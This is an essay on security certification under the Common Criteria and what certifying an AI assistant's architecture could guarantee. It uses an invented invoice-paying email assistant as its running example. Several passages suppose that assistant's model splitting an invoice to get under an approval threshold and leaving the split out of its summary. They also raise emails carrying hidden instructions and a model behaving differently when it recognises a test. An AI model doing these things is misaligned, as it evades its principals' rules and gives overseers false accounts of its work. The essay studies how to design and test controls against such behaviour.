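# What certifying an AI system's architecture can and cannot guarantee about its safety

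## How a product is certified and what must hold for the certificate to mean safety

In security certification, a recognised body examines a computer product against written requirements and, if the product meets them, issues a certificate that says so publicly. The US government began issuing such certificates in the 1980s for computers that held military secrets, and companies now seek them for products such as smartcards, firewalls, payment terminals and printers. Most follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for specifying and evaluating the security of IT products, which the standards organisations ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408. Its general part is now in its fifth edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

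Some proposals would extend the method to AI systems. The behaviour of an AI system's trained model comes from numbers (weights) set by training rather than from written rules. An evaluator cannot check these weights line by line like a program, so the proposals focus on what surrounds the model. A certifier would confirm that the developer built the system to an approved architectural pattern, which prescribes how components are arranged and connected. The pattern is meant to secure a property no matter what some of the components do. Whether a buyer can conclude from such a certificate that the system is safe is a separate question, one that buyers of certified security products have faced for four decades.

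### Who does what

Buyers want certificates because they cannot judge the products themselves. According to the standard, as quoted in a course for developers by the product evaluation company atsec (2024), many owners of valuable data lack the expertise to judge security controls and do not want to rely only on the developer's word. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, Anderson (2020) calls this a market for lemons, in which bad products drive out good ones because customers cannot measure quality.

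The vendor, one of four parties involved in certification, writes a security target, a document that states the vendor's claims about a particular product and the boundary of what will be evaluated. Everything inside that boundary is the target of evaluation, which may be the whole product or only part of it. The vendor can write the claims from scratch or adopt a protection profile, a reusable document that sets out the threats, assumptions and requirements for a class of products.

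A laboratory then examines the target of evaluation against the security target. Its staff read the vendor's documents, repeat some of the vendor's tests, add their own and look for weaknesses. The evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, indicates how deep this examination goes, not how strong the product is. The laboratory reports its findings to the scheme, the national or EU body that supervises laboratories. If the scheme has no objection, it issues the certificate and a public certification report.

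In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the scheme through a programme called NIAP. According to the Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2025), NIAP oversees the testing laboratories, validates their results and certifies the products that pass. The EU divides these tasks between accredited certification bodies, which issue the certificates, and a national authority, which monitors those bodies and checks a sample of at least 4% of certificates each year (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482*, 2024). The regulation does not allow vendors to assess their own products.

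The buyer comes last and often has no say in the security target, but can read it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) requires the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to publish the security target behind each EU certificate along with the certification report.

### One certificate from start to finish

On 26 June 2026 atsec certified Blancco File Eraser. The program overwrites files on Windows computers so that nobody can recover them, and produces a record of each erasure for auditors. It is a convenient example because nearly everything about it is small. *Certification Report* (Hedberg, 2026) covers the whole case in 21 pages.

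The vendor, a Finnish company, named one threat in its security target: someone gets hold of a storage device after the program has erased sensitive files and recovers the contents with software or hardware tools. It added one policy, that users get a report of what the program erased, when, by which standard and how successfully. It also listed four assumptions, which the customer has to ensure, not the product: that users are trained and competent and follow the manuals; that the hardware, firmware and operating system work correctly and have no undocumented side effects that matter for security; that the clock is right; and that the customer has somewhere to keep the erasure reports.

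The boundary is just as narrow. It includes version 8.7.1 of the program and three manuals, on listed versions of Windows, with six methods of overwriting. The program does not support erasing compressed files on NTFS, the usual Windows file system, so a customer with many such files needs a different product.

The evaluators worked at EAL2, plus one component on how the vendor handles reported flaws. They checked that the vendor's tests covered all the security requirements and every applicable overwriting method, repeated a sample of those tests and devised more. They tested the Data Center edition, but the certificate also covers the Home and Enterprise editions, which share its version number and its core erasing and reporting functions. A certification body then reviewed the evaluators' work and issued a five-year certificate. atsec was both the laboratory and the certification body,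 and the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration was the national authority.

Hedberg reports that, for the product's intended use, its evaluated functions counter every threat it faces, but the security target lists only one threat. The disclaimer near the front claims much less. In it, the issuer ties the certificate to the certification requirements at the time of issue, calls it "not related to the product itself", and declines to warrant that the product is fit for purpose or free of defects. The quoted phrase is an overstatement, since people did test the program. Still, the issuer expressly does not promise that erased files are permanently gone from every disk, no matter who has it.

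### From the Ware report to the EU scheme

The procedure descends from the work of a task force that Willis Ware chaired for the US Department of Defense. Its 1970 report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, dealt with classified information on shared computers. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) examines which parts of that report later schemes kept and which they dropped.

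Ware proposed three kinds of certification. In design certification, experts would test whether the hardware and software safeguards worked as intended and together gave acceptable protection. In installation certification, inspectors would visit the site to examine the installed equipment and the procedures and administration of the organisation that ran it. Recertification would repeat some of this from time to time. The inspectors were to act for the head of the agency responsible for the system, so the party that bore the risk also controlled the examination.

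The Department of Defense turned these ideas into the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. The NSA evaluated products under it from 1985 to 2000. The classes ran from C1, for systems with any access control at all, to A1, for those with a formally verified design. Between them, the requirements became increasingly architectural. From B1 upwards, the system rather than the individual user had to control who could read what, and at B3 the part that enforced this had to be minimal, tamper-resistant and open to formal analysis. A system's class determined which levels of classified material it could hold together. A B3 system, for example, could hold Confidential, Secret and Top Secret material. Approving a product for its architecture is therefore as old as product certification itself. The Orange Book covered a single policy, the protection of classified information,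 and one agency was responsible for it. Its weakness was that evaluation was slow. Anderson writes that it could take two or three years at the taxpayer's expense, and that evaluated products were always obsolete.

European governments wrote their own criteria, ITSEC, in the early 1990s. Under ITSEC the vendor arranged the evaluation, which had previously been done by the government that would rely on the product. The United States and its allies kept the European model when they merged their national criteria into the Common Criteria, mostly in 1994 and 1995. Vendors have chosen and paid the laboratories ever since.

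The Common Criteria also dropped the Orange Book's single policy. Anyone may propose a protection profile for any kind of product. Murdoch and colleagues mention evaluations of identification systems for household rubbish bins and of devices that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars. This made the standard far more useful, but the word "certified" no longer carried information by itself. A buyer could learn from an Orange Book class roughly what the system protected and against whom, but to learn this from a Common Criteria certificate, the buyer must also read the security target.

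Governments then agreed to recognise one another's certificates. In Europe, the 1999 agreement of SOG-IS, a group of senior officials for information security, made recognition depend on the evaluators having worked "in a duly professional manner" to published criteria. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement began with five countries in 1998 and had 35 by July 2025, according to DoD OIG, but its members generally recognise only evaluations up to assurance level EAL2 or against a profile developed jointly across countries. If a certificate includes deeper examination, other members recognise that part only up to the limit, as BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains for the German scheme.

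The newest layer is EUCC, the EU's own scheme based on the Common Criteria. It has applied since 27 February 2025 and replaced the member states' national schemes for the products it covers. ENISA (2025) announced that the French agency ANSSI had issued the first two certificates within weeks, both at the higher of the scheme's two levels. Anderson called the world of evaluation before sale "moribund" in 2020, a year after the UK withdrew from issuing certificates. That was premature as a forecast for the institution, given the new EU scheme and this year's edition of the standard, but it may well be right that such evaluations fail to keep up with modern software. The legal basis for EUCC may change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would replace the Cybersecurity Act.

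### Conformance, assurance and guarantee

People who talk about certificates tend to confuse three ideas. One is conformance, which means that a product meets a written requirement. The file eraser conforms to its security target as long as it does what the target specifies, even if the target was written for the wrong threat.

Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about a system is true, and it comes in degrees. Anderson defines it as an estimate of how likely a system is not to fail in a particular way, so one can have good grounds for confidence about one kind of failure and none about another. ISO/IEC likewise writes in the introduction to the standard that evaluation "establishes a level of confidence" that products meet their requirements.

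A guarantee is a claim that follows with certainty from stated assumptions, as in a proof. For example, if a program overwrites every disk block that held a file, and the disk writes to the blocks the program specifies, then no software can read the old contents from those blocks. Some drives write the new data elsewhere without reporting it and leave the old data in place. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to those drives because they violate the second assumption.

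A case from Sweden shows how easily a buyer can misread what a certificate covers. In March 2025 Clavister (2025), a firewall maker, announced that its "latest AI-powered software" had achieved certification at EAL4+. The announcement also described the product's new AI-based threat detection, and the chief executive said that the certification validated the "security, reliability, and robustness" of the company's firewall technology. CSEC's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2025) covers two numbered builds of a firewall. In June Clavister (2025) clarified that the AI functions were not part of the security target, which defined the scope of the certification. Nothing suggests that the firewall failed to conform or that the laboratory did poor work, but a reader of the first announcement would have thought that the certification included an examination of the AI functions. Applicants under EUCC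 must now commit to promoting a product as certified only within the scope of its certificate.

### An assistant that can pay invoices

A company might use an AI assistant to read its incoming email, draft replies, pick out invoices and pay them from the company's bank account. A trained model reads the messages and decides what to do, and ordinary software connects it to the mailbox and the bank. This system can go wrong in three ways.

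Outsiders may attack the assistant. For example, a fraudster might send a forged invoice, or hide a line in an email telling the assistant to forward the contracts folder, which the model then mistakes for an instruction it should follow.

The company's own people may misuse it. A clerk asks it to pay a relative's shell company, or to search a manager's correspondence.

The trained model may also act badly without an attacker or a dishonest employee. It might split a large invoice into two payments to stay below an approval threshold and finish the task, then leave the split out of its summary. This is misalignment, a trained model's tendency to pursue goals or behave in ways that its developers and users did not intend.

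Suppose the assistant's vendor based its security target on the file eraser's. The document would list attack by outsiders as a threat. It would leave out misuse, because it would assume competent users who follow the manual. It could also leave out misalignment, because the eraser's target assumes a platform that works correctly and has no undocumented side effects, and the vendor could count the trained model as part of the platform. The laboratory could then do faultless work, and the scheme could certify the assistant, without anyone having examined misuse or misalignment.

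An architectural pattern can limit what a model does without assuming that the model behaves well. In one such pattern, the model has no connection to the bank. It sends each payment request to a small separate program, which pays only accounts on a supplier list and never more than 5,000 euros a day. The finance department keeps the list. The model cannot change the list or the limit, and there is no other path to the bank. If all this holds and the small program works correctly, the pattern guarantees that, whatever the model does, no money reaches an account off the list and no more than 5,000 euros leaves in a day. The guarantee does not depend on why the model made a request, so it applies equally to a model that a fraudster has fooled, one that a clerk has misdirected and one that is misaligned.

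Even with the guarantee, a listed supplier might receive the same payment twice, confidential mail might go out in a reply, or a finance employee could add the shell company to the list.

A certificate for the assistant would record that evaluators had found one version of it to conform to the pattern, but it would not itself be that guarantee. The proof applies only if the real system matches the one on paper. Evaluators have to judge that match from evidence, which makes it a matter of assurance.

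### The four premises

Concluding that a system is safe because it is certified requires four premises. Safety here means safety from one named harm, such as a payment to a fraudster, and the argument must be made separately for each harm.

1. Requirements premise: meeting the requirements would prevent the harm.
2. Product premise: the product meets them.
3. Conditions premise: the system in use is the one evaluated, under the conditions assumed.
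4. Evaluator premise: those who say so looked properly and reported truthfully.

If the first three premises hold, the harm does not occur. The fourth matters to the buyer, who cannot see whether the product meets its requirements and has only the certificate to go by. The product premise is still needed, because a careful and honest laboratory can miss a flaw. The assistant may also meet every requirement even though nobody checked, in which case the buyer is safe but has no good reason to think so.

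The people who run certification already recognize these premises. In a passage that atsec quotes, the standard separates the "sufficiency" of security controls from their "correctness". Sufficiency, which is close to the requirements premise, concerns whether the controls would counter the threats if they worked. Correctness concerns whether they do work, which is close to the product premise. Ware's installation certification and recertification were meant to address the conditions premise. Murdoch and colleagues class the Orange Book and the Common Criteria as design certification only, and argue that without inspecting the installed system it is hard to say whether it has the certified properties in practice. EU applicants promise that the products they sell will be "strictly identical" to the one certified. This helps with half of the conditions premise, since identical products can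 still end up in conditions that nobody assumed. The European agreement's phrase about professional conduct expresses the evaluator premise.

Each of the four premises can fail for the assistant while the other three hold. The requirements premise fails for the harm of leaked contracts because the pattern has no rule about outgoing mail. The product premise fails if a programmer leaves in a test interface through which the model can reach the bank directly, and the laboratory looks carefully but misses it. The conditions premise fails if the company connects the assistant to a second bank account that bypasses the small program, though neither the vendor nor the laboratory is at fault. The remaining premise fails if the laboratory only reads the design diagrams and falsely reports that it tried the interfaces.

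### Two calculations

The figures in this part are invented and serve only to show how the argument behaves.

Suppose the requirements premise holds with probability 0.9. Suppose the product premise holds with probability 0.9 given that the requirements premise does, and so on down the list, each with probability 0.9 given the ones before it. The probability that all four hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561,

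or about 0.66. Four premises that each look solid secure the conclusion about two times in three. To secure it nine times in ten, each would have to hold with probability of about 0.974. Work on one premise alone soon stops paying. If evaluators examined the product so thoroughly that the product premise became certain, the total would rise only to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, about 0.73.

The figure of 0.66 is the probability that all four premises hold. Harm may fail to occur for other reasons, for instance because no fraudster ever writes to the company, so 0.66 is a lower bound on the probability of safety rather than an estimate of it. The calculation also assumes that each premise has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before. If we knew only that each premise, taken separately, had a probability of 0.9, the chance that all four hold could lie anywhere from 0.6, if no two ever fail together, to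 0.9, if they always fail together. A careless vendor may well get several things wrong at once, which pushes the chance towards the upper end.

The second calculation estimates how much a buyer can learn about a product from its certificate. Suppose vendors submit 1,000 products, 30% of which have a serious flaw of a kind the requirements cover. The laboratory rejects 60% of the flawed products and mistakenly rejects 5% of the sound ones.

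| | Seriously flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 180 | 35 | 215 |
| Certified | 120 | 665 | 785 |

Of the 785 certified products, 120 (about 15%) are flawed. Certification has halved the risk for a buyer who could not otherwise tell good products from bad. This is the main argument for certification, but many certified products are still flawed. A better laboratory that rejected 90% of the flawed products would certify only 30 of them, and about 4% of certified products would then be flawed.

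Now suppose that 30% of the products contain a trained model that tends to split payments and hide it, a harm the requirements never mention because they deal only with outsiders. The laboratory has no test for this tendency and no ground for rejecting a product that has it. It still rejects 21.5% of all products for other reasons, and if the tendency is unrelated to those reasons, it rejects the same percentage of products with the tendency as without it. About 235 of the 300 affected products then pass and make up 30% of the 785 certified products, the same share as among the products submitted.

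The algebra shows why. Let f be the share of flawed products, d the fraction of flawed products that the laboratory rejects and a the fraction of sound products that it rejects. The share of flawed products among the certified ones is then

f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − a)].

With f = 0.3, d = 0.6 and a = 0.05, this gives the 15% above. For a harm that the requirements never mention, d equals a, so (1 − d) cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving f. A higher assurance level or a more careful laboratory doesn't change that, because both widen the gap between d and a only for flaws that evaluators have been told to look for.

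A defender of certification can object that flaws are often correlated, since a vendor who is careless about one thing is often careless about another. This is partly right. Suppose half of the products with a covered flaw also have the hidden tendency, while only about 21% of the others do, which keeps the overall share at 30%. Rejecting products for the covered flaw then also removes some with the hidden tendency, and the share among certified products falls to about 26%. That reduction is small even though the assumed link is fairly strong. To reduce the share further, somebody has to write a requirement that covers the harm itself.

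## Protection profiles and the choice of what to certify

Whoever writes a protection profile decides which harms evaluators look for in a whole class of products. The requirements premise therefore depends largely on a document finished before the evaluation began.

### What a profile contains

The National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) sets requirements for general-purpose operating systems. It is a useful example because it is short and Microsoft later had Windows 2000 evaluated against it.

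A profile starts with the security problem, stated as threats, policies and assumptions like those in the file eraser's security target. Common Criteria (2022), the standard's general part, includes accidents and computer processes as well as people among the agents behind a threat.

The NSA based its profile on three policies rather than a list of threats: only authorised people may use the system, they may see only what they need to know, and they are accountable for what they do. It also made seven assumptions, including that administrators are not careless, negligent or hostile (A.NO_EVIL_ADM).

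The objectives come next and divide the work between the product and its surroundings. Evaluators check only the product's share. The profile restates that share as functional requirements, in standardised wording from a catalogue, and adds assurance requirements, which set out how evaluators will check that the product meets the functional ones.

Rationale tables link policies to objectives and objectives to requirements. The need-to-know policy, for example, leads to four objectives. One is that the system must not release old information when it reuses a resource, which leads to a requirement to clear the resource before reuse. A reader can follow the tables in either direction to find policies that no requirement serves and requirements that serve no purpose.

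The tables can only show that the requirements cover the problem as the authors stated it. The Common Criteria treat that statement as "axiomatic". How the authors arrived at it is outside the standard's scope, although a note warns that the value of the results depends strongly on the statement's quality. Evaluators also take the assumptions as true without testing them. They can object to an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product, and this is the main check on what authors may assume.

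The standard permits only the conclusion that, if the product meets its functional requirements and its surroundings meet their objectives, the two together counter the listed threats. Countering a threat may mean only making it less likely or less costly, and the standard's examples include buying insurance. The fifth edition (ISO, 2026) keeps the same sequence of clauses on threats, policies, assumptions and objectives.

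### Who writes one

According to the Common Criteria, the usual sponsors of a protection profile are user communities, developers who want a minimum baseline for their type of product, and governments or large companies specifying what they intend to buy. A buyer wants the profile to cover the losses it fears, while a developer wants one that its own product can pass.

A laboratory can evaluate a protection profile, and under the EU rules published by EUR-Lex (2025) the profile can receive its own certificate. The evaluation tests whether the profile is consistent and complete, but it measures completeness only against the problem its writers chose.

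Some schemes don't let vendors choose the requirements their products are certified against. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) reports that the US scheme came to accept only products that claim strict conformance to an approved profile. The profile for web browsers, for instance, covers the handling of cookies, the deletion of browsing data and the isolation of the process that displays pages. A buyer can then compare two browsers on the same requirements, which is hard to do when each vendor writes its own.

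### Windows 2000

In October 2002 Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate for conforming to the Controlled Access profile. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Common Criteria Evaluation and Validation Scheme Validation Report* (2002) confirmed the laboratory's finding that the product met every requirement in the profile and in its own security target. Microsoft (2002) called the certificate a milestone towards a secure platform. Mike Nash, a vice president, said in an interview published by Microsoft that the evaluation covered "the broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system".

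The NSA wrote the profile for a non-hostile and well-managed community of users who face "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security", and expressly excluded determined attacks by hostile, well-funded outsiders. The profile also assumes, under A.PEER, that every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management and security policy. An office that connected its Windows 2000 machines to the Internet violated that assumption.

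*Administering Windows 2000 Security*, Microsoft's guide to the evaluated configuration, explains that the company added threats to the security target beyond those in the profile, but it took most of the assumptions, including A.PEER, from the profile. The National Information Assurance Partnership also described the users less favorably than the NSA had. It said they were "not expected to be trustworthy" and might try to get around the controls, although it called the environment as a whole "relatively benign". The certificate was therefore somewhat relevant to a clerk trying to open a colleague's salary file, but not to a worm arriving from the Internet.

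Jonathan Shapiro wrote in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that, given the profile's limits, users should not connect the computer to the Internet, run email, or install software from developers they do not fully trust. Shapiro, who was then building a research operating system at Johns Hopkins University, argued that an assurance level means nothing to a buyer who does not know the requirements behind it. A program that very reliably paints the screen red can earn EAL4 even if the customer needs one that paints it black. Deeper examination against weak requirements only makes the buyer surer that the product meets an inadequate standard. In his view, no standardised profile for operating systems was more complete, and commercial Unix-type systems such as Linux were no better off than Windows.

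Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003), a guide for people who run Windows networks, distinguished a secure operating system from a "securable" one. The certificate showed that Windows 2000 could meet its requirements when an administrator installed, patched and configured it as specified. The guide acknowledged that the evaluators had left out parts of the system, including email services, web applications, the firewall and remote terminal sessions.

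Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that critics overstate what a certificate claims and then attack the overstatement. He wrote that nobody had said the profile was enough for a computer on the Internet, since its requirements went back to 1985. He said buyers should read the security target and compare it with their own needs. He also corrected Shapiro, who had denied that evaluators at EAL4 have to inspect a sample of the source code.

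Jarvis is right about the code and about what the certificate claims. But both men agreed that a product could meet every requirement in the profile and still be unsafe on the Internet, and this is the point that matters for the requirements premise. Jarvis said that what was missing was mandatory access control, the system-wide control over reading that the Orange Book required from class B1 upwards. A second profile, descended from that class, did require it, but he thought that Windows could not meet that profile. If he was right, the product's design limited which requirements its vendor could choose.

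Buyers did not keep to the narrow reading either. In the mailing-list discussion *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) called EAL4 nowhere near good enough for serious commercial use. Adam Shostack answered that companies did consider such systems good enough to deploy. Shapiro agreed but said the companies were wrong, because attackers routinely broke into the systems.

The requirements premise failed here rather than the conditions premise, even though customers connected the machines. Which premise fails depends on how many customers break the assumption. A single company that leaves its server room unlocked is at fault, but when ordinary use of a product violates an assumption, the fault is in the profile, because it assumes conditions that few customers meet.

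### Profiles that leave out the hard part

Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* gives several more cases. A 1999 profile for cash dispensers, by its own account, "elected not to include any security policy", and it missed many problems that were well known at the time. A dispenser could conform to that profile without anyone having checked whether it resisted common frauds.

Protection profiles for smartcards focused on the wrong threat. They emphasized keeping the chip's design secret, through confidentiality agreements with contractors and the shredding of waste. Most real attackers did not need the design, because they probed the chip or measured its power consumption as it worked. A laboratory could confirm that a vendor had taken the required precautions, but these had little effect on whether a thief could extract the keys.

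European law gives legal force to digital signatures made with a certified device, and the first protection profiles for such devices specified a smartcard that guards the signing key. The card has no display, so its owner sees the document only on a PC screen. Malicious software on the PC can show the owner one contract and send the card another to sign, and the resulting signature will be valid. According to Anderson, the profiles exclude the problem of a trusted display because it is too hard.

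No one can certify everything at once, and the Common Criteria let whoever writes an operating system's requirements assume a firewall that somebody else evaluates. Dividing the work is sound as long as somebody does evaluate the other part. In the newer arrangement for remote signing, laboratories certify the hardware that holds the keys and the module that passes it documents to sign, but the service provider's front-end software is only audited.

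Anderson attributes much of this to the sponsors, who write profiles around what their products already do easily. For instance, they include the code that starts a device but leave out most of its operating system. He is a severe critic and treats each case in a few lines, so his examples show that such profiles can pass review, but not how common they are. Sometimes the profile is not at fault. He found a 2007 profile for voting machines reasonably clear, but in his view the weak point of an election is often the system that registers the population, which was a different product.

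### Collaborative profiles

From about 2015 the Common Criteria community tried to end single sponsors' control over protection profiles. Companies in an industry write a collaborative protection profile together, with contributions from governments and academics. The community planned to have one profile for each class of product and to move away from assurance levels. According to Anderson, the plan's backers hoped it would stop competitors from using evaluation against one another.

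In 2020 he judged that vendor interests had completely captured the system outside Europe. American companies were certifying firewalls and routers against profiles that their own industry had written, and Japanese companies were doing the same for printers and fax machines. A certified fax machine behaves as people expect a fax machine to behave, which does not include encrypting faxes. He also thought that the new profiles were undermining the older and stricter European ones, because most customers could not tell the two kinds of certificate apart.

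Defenders of the collaborative profiles can point to the number of people involved and to the review of supporting documents. The Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF, 2026) counts more than 895 participants, most of them in the technical communities that develop specifications such as profiles. Common Criteria's list of approved profiles, *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*, separates profiles that qualify for mutual recognition because their supporting documents have passed a review from those still awaiting one.

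A profile can also require exact conformance, which means that a vendor must copy the profile's statement of the problem and its objectives unchanged, so the vendor cannot add a convenient assumption of its own.

This is a good answer to the charge that each vendor rigs its own test, but a weaker one to the problem illustrated by the fax machine, because an industry can agree unanimously on requirements its members can easily meet. Exact conformance also prevents a vendor from having its product evaluated against an additional threat unless the profile provides for it.

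### Profiles for AI systems

Anyone writing a protection profile for AI would have few existing components to use. *AI and Cybersecurity*, a slide deck from the EU agency ENISA, lists new protection profiles and new functional and assurance components among the prerequisites for covering AI under EUCC. In February 2026, ISO/IEC began a project to supply some of these. The document is still under development. According to ISO, it will contain notes on how to apply the existing assurance requirements to AI, and the working group is also considering a new class of functional requirements specific to AI.

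One group has already proposed an "agnostic" profile, meaning one meant for any system based on machine learning, whichever technique its developers used. The group's work is the subject of *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act*, a talk scheduled for 1 October 2026 at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome.

The profile is also modular, meaning that a base document covers what all products of a type share, and add-on modules cover features that only some of them have. The smartcard industry uses this structure. Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026) presents a base profile for security chips together with modules for functions such as secure data loading. An AI profile could have one module for systems that read email and another for systems that make payments. The presenters do not appear to have published the text of their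 profile, so its actual modules are unknown.

Evaluators of AI security have tended to attack the model itself. In the abstract, the presenters propose instead to use conventional vulnerability analysis and penetration testing on the AI-specific assets defined in CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard *prEN 18282*. This is practical because laboratories already know how to do such testing and can repeat it. The method suits threats from outsiders who want to steal a model or tamper with its training data. The abstract does not mention harm that the model causes when no one is attacking it.

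### A short profile for the email assistant

The profile below is an invented example for the invoice-paying assistant. It is far shorter than a real profile and follows the naming conventions of the NSA's. It keeps the small payment program, with its supplier list and daily limit, and adds a second small program for outgoing mail.

| | Threats and assumptions |
|---|---|
| T.FRAUD | An outsider sends an email that leads the model to request a payment to the outsider or to send out confidential files. |
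| T.MISUSE | An employee tells the assistant to pay an account that is not a supplier's or to send confidential files to a friend. |
| T.MODEL | With no one prompting it, the trained model takes steps that its users do not want and leaves them out of its summary. |
| A.STAFF | The people who keep the supplier list and approve outgoing mail are competent and honest. |
| A.PLATFORM | The servers and operating system keep the model away from the bank and mail connections, as their manuals describe. |
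| A.MODEL | The model does not pursue aims of its own. |

The authors then set three objectives for the product, each with a functional requirement.

| Objective | Matching requirement |
|---|---|
| O.PAY: money goes only to listed suppliers, up to the daily limit | The payment program alone holds the bank credentials and refuses every request outside the list or the limit. |
| O.MAIL: nothing leaves the company unseen | The mail program holds each message to an outside address until an employee other than the requester approves its text and attachments. |
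| O.RECORD: staff need not rely on the assistant's own account | Both small programs log every request and its outcome, and the model cannot change the log. |

The catalogue's existing components for access control and audit records cover these requirements, and the NSA used both in 1999. For assurance, the evaluators would read all the source code of the two small programs and search for any other route from the model to the bank or the mail server.

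The rationale has to connect each threat to something that counters it. O.PAY and O.MAIL counter T.FRAUD. They also counter T.MISUSE, and O.RECORD helps identify the culprit. For T.MODEL, the rationale can cite A.MODEL. Strictly, the profile would restate A.MODEL as an objective for the environment, requiring the model's supplier to deliver a model that works as intended. The tables are then complete, with every threat matched to an objective.

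Suppose the company has told the assistant to ask a manager before it pays any invoice above 2,000 euros, and the model splits a 3,600-euro invoice into two payments of 1,800. The supplier is on the list and the total is under the daily limit, so the payment program accepts both requests. The log shows two ordinary payments. The model has got around the company's rule even though every requirement is met. The evaluators had no reason to look for this, because the protection profile's assumptions excluded it.

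The Common Criteria appear to forbid the assumption A.MODEL if the model is inside the boundary of the target of evaluation. They allow assumptions only about the target's surroundings, never about its behaviour, because evaluation exists to test claims about the target.

But many vendors rent their model from another company and cannot give a laboratory the evidence needed to examine it. The standard treats a third-party component in that position as part of the surroundings and requires an objective that it works as intended. The vendor then has to include an assumption very like A.MODEL. An evaluator could still reject that assumption as unrealistic, and the documented cases of models acting outside their instructions would be grounds for doing so.

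### Turning the assumption into a requirement

"The model does not pursue aims of its own" cannot become a requirement as it stands, because no test result would settle whether it is true. Whoever writes the protection profile has to replace it with something an evaluator could observe.

A protection profile can omit the assumption A.MODEL and treat the model as a possible attacker. The standard permits this because its list of threat agents includes computer processes. The threat T.MODEL then needs an objective for the product. To counter split invoices, for example, the payment program could add up everything paid to a supplier over 30 days and hold any payment that takes the sum above 2,000 euros until a manager approves it. To test this, the evaluators replace the model with a program that sends whatever requests they like. If they find no sequence of requests that gets past the rule,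 the result applies to any model that the vendor installs later. The rule makes more work for the manager, who must now also approve the second of two honest bills for 1,500 euros.

This works for harms that a simple program can detect, but not for a misleading summary of a contract, because no small program can distinguish a misleading summary from a fair one. The protection profile needs a requirement on the model's behaviour to cover that case, and the requirement has to specify the behaviour, the test cases, the highest acceptable rate and the number of trials.

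The NSA's profile has a similar numerical requirement, that the chance of guessing a password in a single attempt be no more than one in a million. An evaluator can calculate that chance by counting the possible passwords, but has to run a model to estimate how often it misleads its users.

Suppose the authors will accept at most one misleading summary in 1,000, and want a model with a higher rate to have no more than a 5% chance of passing. If p is the rate and the model must get through n independent trials without a failure, they need

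(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

With p = 0.001, n must be at least 2,995, which is feasible if judging each summary takes little work. The standard is also modest, since an assistant that fails at the permitted rate and summarises 10,000 documents a year would mislead its users about ten times a year. Lowering the permitted rate to one in 100,000 raises the requirement to about 300,000 trials without a failure.

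The figures also depend on the test documents resembling those the assistant will process, and on the model behaving the same way in the laboratory as in use. The second condition is itself an assumption about the model. It is narrower than A.MODEL and can be partly checked, but a model that can recognise a test may violate it.

Much then depends on who drafts the first widely used AI profile and which type of conformance they require. Under strict conformance, a vendor may add threats to the profile's list but may not assume away a threat that the profile assigns to the product. If the profile assigns T.MODEL to the product, no vendor can reintroduce A.MODEL. If the profile omits T.MODEL and requires exact conformance, a vendor that has solved the problem cannot have its solution evaluated under that profile.

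## Assurance levels and the depth of evaluation

Once a security target has fixed the requirements, evaluators check whether the product meets them. They can simply try the product out, or spend a year or more examining its design and code. The seven evaluation assurance levels are standard packages of this work. Common Criteria (2022) sets out the tasks in each package, and iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026) shows that the latest edition keeps all seven. A higher level strengthens only the product premise, because closer examination doesn't change the requirements.

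### What evaluators do at each level

The standard groups the tasks into classes and divides each class into families. Development (ADV) covers the design documents and the source code. Tests (ATE) covers testing by the vendor and the evaluators, and vulnerability assessment (AVA) covers the search for weaknesses, including attempts to break in. Life-cycle support (ALC) covers the vendor's working practices, such as how it tracks versions, protects its development site and delivers the product. Two more classes cover the manuals and the security target.

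Each family has numbered components, and those with higher numbers require more work. The vulnerability analysis family, for example, starts with component 1 at EAL1 and reaches component 5 at EAL6.

| Level and official name | Design and code | Tests | Attackers to withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | A basic description of the interfaces | Evaluators run their own tests | Basic, using publicly known weaknesses |
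| EAL2, structurally tested | Adds a basic design and an account of the security architecture | The vendor tests too, and evaluators repeat a sample | Basic |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | Adds an architectural design | The vendor's tests cover more of the security functions | Basic |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Adds a complete interface specification, a modular design and source code | As at EAL3 | Enhanced-basic |
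| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Adds a semi-formal design and well-structured modules | Tests reach the individual modules | Moderate |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | Adds a formal model of some security policies, a simple layered structure and a full mapping to the code | The vendor has to show rigorous coverage | High |
| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | Adds a formal specification and a formal high-level design | Tests reach the code, and evaluators repeat all the vendor's tests | High |

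A semi-formal description uses a restricted notation with a defined meaning, such as a state diagram. A formal description uses mathematics, so people can prove things about it.

An evaluator can complete EAL1 without help from the vendor. From EAL2 up, the vendor must provide design information and test results, though under the standard this should take no more effort than good commercial practice does. EAL3 adds checks on whether somebody could tamper with the product during development.

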